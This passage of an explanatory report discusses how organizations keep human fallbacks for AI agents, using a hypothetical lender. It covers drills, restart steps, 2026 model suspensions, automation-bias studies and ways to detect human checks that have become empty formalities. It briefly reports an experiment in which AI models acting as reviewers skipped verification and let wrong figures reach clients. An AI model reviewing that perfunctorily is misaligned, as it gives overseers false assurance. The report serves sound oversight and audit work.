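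The time needed to clear the backlog, in days, is the number of files waiting divided by how many more files are cleared than arrive each day. The next table shows the result for a backlog of 8,000 files, with 2,000 new ones arriving daily.

| Who clears the backlog | Files cleared a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, running day and night | 6,000 | 2 |
| Agent, 12 hours a day | 3,000 | 8 |
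| Agent, office hours only | 2,000 | Never |
| Fifty checkers, ten hours a day | 2,500 | 16 |

The order of work makes little difference to recovery if the agent comes back at full speed. Taking the quickest files first would leave 7,000 waiting instead of 8,000. The only benefit would be that the agent finishes six hours sooner, and 1,050 urgent customers would lose their place in the queue.

### Bringing the agent back

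Before putting the agent back into use, the lender has to find and repair the fault, then run the repaired version on the 3,000 stored files from the parallel run.

Staff must also enter any decisions they recorded outside the usual software. At two minutes each, 2,000 decisions take 67 hours, or a day's work for more than eight people. If they skip this step, the agent will treat those files as unchecked and may send customers a second, contradictory answer.

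Files that the agent was handling when it failed should go into a separate queue. NATS's engineers had trouble restarting their system because the faulty flight plan was still first in line. Each time they reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again.

The agent should then return in shadow mode, silently checking the same files as the people. If it checks 400 files a day for three days and makes no errors, the lender can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such files is below 0.25 percent. But three quarters of these 1,200 files are urgent, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

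During shadow mode, the backlog grows by another 1,600 files a day. After three days, 12,800 files would be waiting, and the agent would need just over three more days to clear them. The lender can avoid most of this delay by having the agent also check the waiting files during the shadow period and holding back the results. In three days the agent can check 18,000 files, which is more than enough. The lender then releases the results in batches that its payments staff can handle if the agent passes the test, or discards them if it fails.

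By then the oldest ordinary files would have waited eight working days, two short of the limit. A week-long suspension therefore leaves room for about five days in shadow mode. The lender could then let the agent decide ordinary files while the checkers keep the urgent ones for a few more days. This gives the agent most of the files first and keeps people on the cases where a mistake would be hardest to repair.

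### Drills

A written procedure will contain mistakes that people discover only by trying it. The lender can start with simple, safe drills and build up to working a full day without the agent.

| Drill | What people do | What it can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers and checkers talk through a suspension for two hours | Unclear authority, missing phone numbers, steps that nobody owns | People assume that things will work |
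| Access test | All ten checkers log in and open five files without the agent | Lapsed accounts, missing permissions, an outdated manual | Almost none |
| Silent agent | Checkers handle the day's urgent files while the agent runs in shadow mode | Speed, errors, problems with triage | Some late files |
| AI-off day | The lender switches the agent off completely | Other work that depends on the agent without anyone knowing | Late files, undetected errors, trouble restarting |

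In a tabletop exercise, the organizer should keep asking for details. If a manager says the checkers would start within half an hour, the organizer can ask who would phone them and who would do their other work. The organizer can also add complications, such as two absent checkers or a broker demanding to know where 50 files are.

Keeping the agent running silently makes a live drill safer, because staff can compare its decisions with the checkers' before any money goes out and have a senior colleague settle the differences. But this drill won't reveal every hidden dependence. For instance, the agent may also be turning photographed payslips into text for another department, and the lender would find out only by switching it off.

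A full AI-off day would leave 1,600 ordinary files waiting in the evening. The agent could clear them in about six and a half hours that night, so a lender with ten capable checkers can hold such a drill without much harm. NATS could not, because deliberately cutting its processing from 800 flight plans an hour to 60 on a summer day would cause the disruption that the drill was meant to prepare for. An organization in that position can practice on a copy of the system, or on live work at a very quiet time.

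The lender should measure three things in particular:

- **Time to stable manual work.** Ten checkers should finish 50 files an hour. The lender could measure the time from the halt order until they have kept up that rate for an hour. If they need two hours to get going and finish nothing in the meantime, they will have time for exactly 300 files that day, all of them urgent. If they need three, 50 urgent files will be late.
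- **Error rate.** At their usual rate, the checkers would make about five mistakes in 400 files. One drill can therefore reveal only a large increase, and the lender should combine the results of several.
- **Share of staff who have taken part.** The same two checkers could be absent from every drill. The count should also include supervisors, technical staff and the former checkers on the recall list.

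Every live drill needs a stopping rule. For example, the lender might bring the agent back if the checkers have finished fewer than 150 urgent files by midday. The supervisor should know how to bring the agent back before the drill begins, and should not schedule a drill at month-end or just after changing the agent. Staff can know the dates of the first drills in advance, but later drills should surprise the checkers, because a real failure will come without warning.

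### A proposal to prove 72 hours without AI

One proposal would make this kind of drill a formal requirement for chemical plants. A plant would have to prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI while staying within agreed limits for errors. Its managers would report how long staff took to reach safe manual control, how many errors they made, and what share of staff had taken part in drills. The argument for the proposal draws on experience with pilots and other operators of automated systems, not on trials in chemical plants.

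Such plants already have automatic safety systems that can shut down a unit within seconds, independently of any AI. The proposal is about keeping the plant running afterwards. At present, AI in these plants mostly advises operators or adjusts settings, so losing it would probably slow production rather than stop it. The worry is that operators will lose their skills.

A 72-hour test covers nine eight-hour shifts, including nights, so one well-prepared crew could not pass it for everyone. A pass-or-fail requirement is also harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a general promise of human oversight. But three days of unfamiliar work on a high-pressure unit could cause an accident. A plant should rehearse in a simulator first, then switch off the AI for one shift at a time, with experienced operators present and the automatic safety systems active.

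The same number would suit other organizations badly. The lender would pass a three-day test easily, since it would have 4,800 ordinary files waiting at the end and none would be late. Passing would not show whether it could handle a three-week suspension, when ordinary files start to exceed their limit. An organization should base the test's length on its impact tolerance and the longest interruption it expects people to cover.

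### When the AI does not come back soon

Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 led to interruptions much longer than an outage. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the company would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government would lift the controls and that users could expect the models back. Customers were therefore without the models for at least two and a half weeks.

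The other dispute, over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model Claude, gave users more time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes an order of 6 March to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. A lender that needs five months to test a replacement could just about meet such a deadline. But some users may lose access earlier than others. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use Mythos 5 by late June.

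The courts then disagreed. On 28 August, FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that a district judge had found the government's actions illegal. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court, ruling four weeks later on a different legal basis, let the Pentagon continue removing Claude. Neither ruling addressed how government employees should do the work without Claude. An organization caught in such a dispute can't know whether it needs a fallback for a few weeks or a permanent replacement, so it would be wise to start testing another model immediately while its people handle the urgent work.

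Rebuilding human expertise can take years. Ford has hired 350 veteran engineers over the last three years, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some had worked for Ford before, and others came from its suppliers. The new hires train younger staff, reprogram AI tools that were not working well, and hold weekly reviews to find design faults before production. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had not paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers.

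Ford still uses an AI inspection system with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, and credits the combination of AI and human expertise for its better quality. The company rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power. It also made other changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the engineers. Ford still expected recalls to cost more than $1 billion that year. It could spend three years recruiting because its factories kept running in the meantime.

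## When duplicate work stops protecting anything

A human process that passes every drill in its first year can stop protecting anything by its third. Suppose the lender's ten checkers still check 80 files a day between them, both for practice and to catch the agent's mistakes. The monthly risk report lists this work as a safeguard and shows that the checkers agree with the agent on 99.9 percent of files. But last spring the software supplier started showing the agent's decision at the top of each file, and most checkers now read it before they open the payslips.

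Duplicate work stops protecting anything when it can neither reveal an AI error nor keep people able to take over, even if people still do it and the organization still reports it as a safeguard. Work that still does one of these may be worth keeping. Checkers who practice on last year's loan files learn nothing about the agent's current decisions, but they could take over tomorrow. An accountant who compares the agent's loan approvals with later missed payments might discover a fault, even though she has never checked a loan file and couldn't take over the work.

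A check that finds no errors may still be working. If the agent made no mistakes in last week's 400 files, even the best checkers would have found none. The lender needs to know whether its own checkers would have caught a mistake, and only a test can establish that. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need direct evaluation.

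### Seeing the AI's answer first

The easiest way to undermine a human check is to show people the AI's answer before they have formed their own. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

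These percentages don't transfer directly to other work, because the invented product was wrong on 30 percent of the later cases and people may respond differently to a system that is rarely wrong. But other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

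The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI favorably. If a loan checker can accept the agent's decision with one click but has to fill in six fields to change it, the software encourages agreement.

People don't always defer to AI. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues described earlier, radiologists were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a person. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at West Point, the US military academy, gave their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. They switched to a wrong suggestion at rates of only 3.9 percent in one group and 9.0 percent in the other, perhaps partly because they had already committed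 to an answer.

That experiment counted only cases where people followed bad advice. People can also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested this with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images and then missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

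Both groups uncovered almost all of each blurred board by moving a small viewing window over it. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked in the right places but paid less attention. A supervisor who tracked their mouse movements would have thought both groups were equally careful. Supervisors can use such logs to catch a careless check, but can't use them to prove that someone was paying attention.

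### What happened to double-checking in hospitals

Checks between two people can become just as empty, and researchers have studied this most closely in hospitals. Nurses often have to check certain medicines in pairs. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right drug and dose separately before the two compare answers. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 milligrams of morphine.

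In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Johanna Westbrook (2026) describes her research team's study at an Australian children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the children's records. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did independent checks on 36 of these (1 percent) and primed checks on 3,296, and they skipped or did not finish the check on the other 231.

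A count of completed checks would have shown 94 percent compliance, but errors were about as frequent with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71). These figures include departures from the prescription or the correct procedure but exclude doses given at the wrong time. The comparison is uncertain because so few doses went without a check. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower odds of an error with a double check to 21 percent higher. Double checks may therefore have a moderate benefit, but the study provides no evidence of the large benefit assumed in the policy.

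The result was better where double-checking was optional. When nurses chose to ask a colleague, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they did not. They may have asked when they were unsure, which gave the colleague a question to answer. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful.

Independent checks were too rare on the wards to evaluate, so the team tested them in a randomized simulation with planted errors and 82 nurses. Nurses working alone caught 66 percent of the errors, and pairs making independent checks caught 78 percent. If two people each catch 66 percent and their misses are unrelated, they should catch about 88 percent together (1 − 0.34²). Some of the shortfall probably came from errors that were hard for everyone. Some came from social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Nurses caught fewer errors as the first of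 two checkers than they did alone.

Only experienced nurses benefited from working in pairs, catching 63 percent alone and 83 percent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding another junior employee to a check may therefore not make it safer.

Double-checking also did better than single-checking in an earlier simulation, but most of the pairs using it still missed the error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in which one nurse checked. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that staff could have caught at the double check reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses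 discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the error.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, most of them poor in quality, and found too little evidence to say that double checks work better than single ones. The fair conclusion is that independent checks can help, but primed checks probably help little, and hospitals that require independent checks usually get primed ones.

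### Closed differences, heavy volume and complete records

Each checker may rely on the other. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a related experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, the second person checked less and less often and missed more defects than people working alone. The lender's staff could likewise check less if an AI agent has an excellent record, while the agent's developers could test each new version less thoroughly because they know that people look at the files.

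A checker can also notice a difference and not act on it. In *Double checking medicines*, an interview study, hospital staff described deferring to authority, feeling less responsible, checking automatically and running out of time. A junior nurse whose calculation differs from a senior colleague's may assume the senior is right, and a loan checker may assume the same of the agent.

Suppose the lender's checkers disagree with the agent on 32 of 1,600 files in a month, and a supervisor closes them all as "checker error" to clear the list by Friday. In the parallel run, the adjudicator found the agent wrong in a third of such disagreements, so the supervisor has probably dismissed about 11 of the agent's mistakes.

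High volume leaves reviewers too little time to check the source documents, which is the part of the review that catches errors. The lender's five approvers have 72 seconds per file, which is enough to read the agent's summary but not the payslips. In the opinion article *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Daksha Bhasker (2026) argues that AI systems produce recommendations faster than people can examine them, and that a nominal reviewer gives errors "the false legitimacy of human judgement".

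*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how such errors get through, in an experiment that apparently used AI models as reviewers. They checked drafts of which 30 percent contained a wrong figure. When told the rate was 3 percent, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it, and missed it only where they had not looked. People may behave differently, but an approver with no time to open the payslips is in a similar position.

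Finally, the record of a check can come to matter more than its result. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, whatever its independence or quality. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation, staff found or avoided a median of six out of eight planted hazards but carried out a median of only one of seven double-checking steps, figures that a second signature on a form would not have shown.

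Written policies don't help much if they don't explain how to do the check. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts. Fifty-two required the check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that staff ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observed three English children's wards for 230 hours and found that the formal checks did not fit the way staff worked.

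### Why organizations keep checks that no longer work

Sociologists have explained why such checks survive. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because regulators, professions and the public expect them. The structures bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they improve the work. When they get in the way, staff follow the formal procedure on paper but do the work differently, and managers avoid inspecting too closely. The lender's risk manager has a similar incentive not to test the check, because it already satisfies the board and a test could only give the board a reason to doubt it.

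Michael Power made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine all of an organization's work, so they often examine its system of controls instead. Organizations then design controls that leave auditors a clear trail. An auditor of the lender could easily confirm that a named employee approved each of 2,000 files, but would need days to find out whether the approvals were any good.

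Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines official plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because the planners had little relevant experience to draw on and the plans had little chance of working. They still reassured the public, and often the planners too. A continuity plan that lists "manual checking by approvers" may be a fantasy document too, even if the person who wrote it was sincere.

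Scott Sagan argued that a backup can make an organization less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) considers whether nuclear sites would be safer with more guards. Each guard might be less alert because others are watching. One of the extra guards might be a thief. And managers who feel well protected might take more risks elsewhere.

The last of these effects can outweigh the benefit of a weak check. Suppose the lender's agent is wrong on 0.7 percent of files, but its developers test less because people check every file, and the error rate doubles to 1.4 percent. A check that catches 10 percent of the mistakes would still leave 1.26 percent of files wrong. Customers would be better off with careful developers and no check. The check would have to catch half of all mistakes to bring the error rate back to 0.7 percent.

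These theories rest mainly on case studies. None of them can show that a particular check is empty, because a procedure can satisfy a regulator and also work. The theories do explain why an organization shouldn't expect to discover an empty check by accident, since hardly anyone involved gains from finding it.

Westbrook's history of medication checks fits this account. US hospitals borrowed the idea from engineering in the 1960s, and it spread through policy and professional habit before anyone tested it properly. Halligan and colleagues suggest that English hospitals lengthened their lists of medicines to double-check after local errors. Each addition seemed sensible, and nobody had a comparable reason to remove one.

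### The case for visible checks

A check can be useful even if it rarely finds a mistake. All 82 policies that Halligan and colleagues examined required two people to check at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly to prevent theft. A nurse who wants to steal morphine then needs a careless or dishonest colleague, even if the colleague's check doesn't include recalculating the dose.

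Checks can also support the people who do the work. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured when a colleague checked their preparation. An article from ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, defends independent double checks when hospitals use them selectively and properly. It reports that many staff think the main purpose of these checks is to share responsibility. Sharing responsibility helps a frightened new nurse, but it is also one of the reasons checks fail.

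The lender's human checks would mostly deter people outside the company. A broker who forges payslips might stop if a person could be reading them. Even if people check only a random 4 percent of files, there is a 56 percent chance that a person will see at least one of a broker's 20 forgeries (1 − 0.96²⁰). Visible, effective checks on a sample should deter the broker more than a complete check that everyone knows is a formality.

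Customer trust is a weaker reason to have a person approve each loan. Customers may feel better knowing that a person does, but if that person has 72 seconds and copies the agent's answer, their trust is misplaced and they may lose it after the first scandal. The lender can earn their trust honestly by having people examine a random sample of loans in full and telling customers so.

### Two explanations for 99.9 percent agreement

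Over ten weeks, the lender's checkers review 4,000 files and disagree with the agent on four. An adjudicator finds that the agent was wrong all four times. So few disagreements could mean that the agent is excellent or that the checkers are copying its answers.

| | Excellent agent | Copied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Files checked | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Files the agent got wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Share of these mistakes the checkers caught | 80% | 10% |
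| Disagreements | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Planted mistakes caught, out of 50 | About 40 | About 5 |

The lender can tell these apart with seeded errors. Here it has to plant them in the daily work, with the agent's wrong decision on the screen as usual, to test how people actually check. A hidden block should stop any payment on the planted files. If the checkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the four disagreements represent about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 real mistakes. If they catch only 5, the four represent about 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40.

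Fifty planted errors are enough for this purpose, since catching 40 implies a true detection rate of roughly 67 to 89 percent and catching 5 implies roughly 4 to 21 percent. The lender should spread them over the ten weeks, because checkers who see ten obvious mistakes in one morning will guess that they are being tested. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted defects can overstate how well reviewers find natural ones.

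The lender already had a reason to suspect copying. In the parallel run, its checkers were wrong on 35 of 3,000 files. At that rate, they would disagree with even a perfect agent on about 47 of 4,000 files. To reach 99.9 percent agreement without copying, the checkers would have needed less than a tenth of that error rate. This is possible if the files have become much simpler, but agreement far above people's own accuracy usually means that the two answers are not independent.

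An easier test is to hide the agent's decisions from the checkers for a week. If disagreements rise from the usual zero or one in 400 files to eight, the checkers have been copying the agent's decisions.

### Signs of an empty duplicate

Each sign in this table is a reason to run the test beside it, but none proves that a check is ineffective. People may change few decisions because the agent is very good, and an experienced checker can finish a simple file quickly.

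| Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is close to 100 percent | Hide the AI's answer for a week and see whether disagreements rise | Show the answer only after people have recorded their own |
| Review times are too short to read the case | Time several careful reviews and compare them with the log | Give each person fewer cases, and check a random sample |
| People miss seeded errors | Give them similar cases without the AI's answer | If they now find the errors, change the screen; if not, retrain them |
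| No decision ever changes | Trace the last 20 disagreements to their outcomes | Let checkers hold a case, and have someone independent settle it |
| Staff close most differences quickly, with the same reason | Have an outsider reopen 20 at random | Require evidence for each closure, and drop targets for speed |
| Records are complete even on days when staff were short | Compare signatures with the times people opened the documents | Record the findings, not just a signature |
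| Staff could not work without the AI | Run a drill with the AI off | Restore regular practice, or remove the team from the continuity plan |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further remedies. Reviewers can give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, so agreeing takes more effort, and a second person can audit some of the agreements. The AI can also present a range instead of a single figure. At the lender, a checker who saw a monthly income of "$3,800 to $4,600" would go to the payslip, while "$4,212" is easy to approve without looking.

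### Repair, shrink, practice or close

**Repair** makes sense when mistakes are serious and people can find them under better conditions. Suppose the lender's checkers catch only 5 of the 50 planted errors but still pass their unaided tests. They have kept their skill, so the lender can restore the check by hiding the agent's decision until they record their own. It should do this soon, because people who copy answers are no longer practicing.

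Making double checks independent can also be impractical. The nurses in Westbrook's simulation overwhelmingly said they could not do independent checks on a busy ward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that hospitals would need to change staffing, workflow and even room layouts, and should require double checks only in riskier situations.

**Shrinking** the check to a sample suits work with too much volume to check every item properly. The five approvers see all 2,000 files a day, of which the agent gets about 14 wrong. If they catch 10 percent of the mistakes, they find 1.4 a day. The same five people could instead check 200 random files properly, at 12 minutes each. Those files would contain 1.4 mistakes on average, and at 80 percent detection the approvers would find 1.1. The lender would lose very little protection and gain a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate, and the five approvers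 would get regular practice. If the approvers were already catching half of all mistakes, or seven a day, the lender should keep them reviewing every file.

**Turning the duplicate work into practice** is the right choice when the work reveals little about the AI but keeps people capable. The lender should then stop calling it a check. Practice doesn't need random or current files, so a trainer can choose difficult old ones and tell people afterwards what they missed. Wu and colleagues add that reviewers need enough exposure to AI failures to stay good at finding them, so some of the files should contain real mistakes the agent made.

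Removing a check needs as much care as introducing one. A 24-bed children's intensive care unit replaced double checks of high-risk medicines with single ones, and *Evaluating Independent Double Checks in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2024) followed 37,968 doses over 40 months. Deaths, length of stay and reported medication errors did not change significantly. The share of nurses who favored single checks rose from 59 to 94 percent. But staff report only some of their errors, and may never notice those a better check would have caught.

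British researchers plan to measure errors more directly. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes how six NHS hospital services will stop routine double-checking, with observers on the wards before and after the change. The electronic records will no longer require a second signature for most of these medicines. Newly qualified nurses can still ask a colleague about a particular step, such as a difficult calculation. The services will start at different times over three months so that the researchers can correct problems as they arise. The lender could do something similar by ending the check for car loans first and measuring the agent's errors with the same blind sample before and after.

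The lender must also tell the board what it has closed. If the approvers were the listed fallback for urgent files, those files now have no fallback even on paper, and the lender must find a new one or openly accept the risk.

Organizations tend to postpone this choice, so each duplicate process needs a review date, perhaps every six months. The manager responsible brings the latest results for blind disagreements, seeded errors and unaided work, and someone outside the team decides. If the manager brings no evidence, the lender takes the process off its list of safeguards that day. If the manager still has none three months later, the duplicate work stops. The delay keeps a good check from being ended just because its manager was on leave.

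Some changes should bring the review forward, such as a new model, the loss of several experienced checkers, or any change to what checkers see on the screen. At the lender, a single software update from the supplier showed the agent's answer to everyone who was supposed to be checking it.
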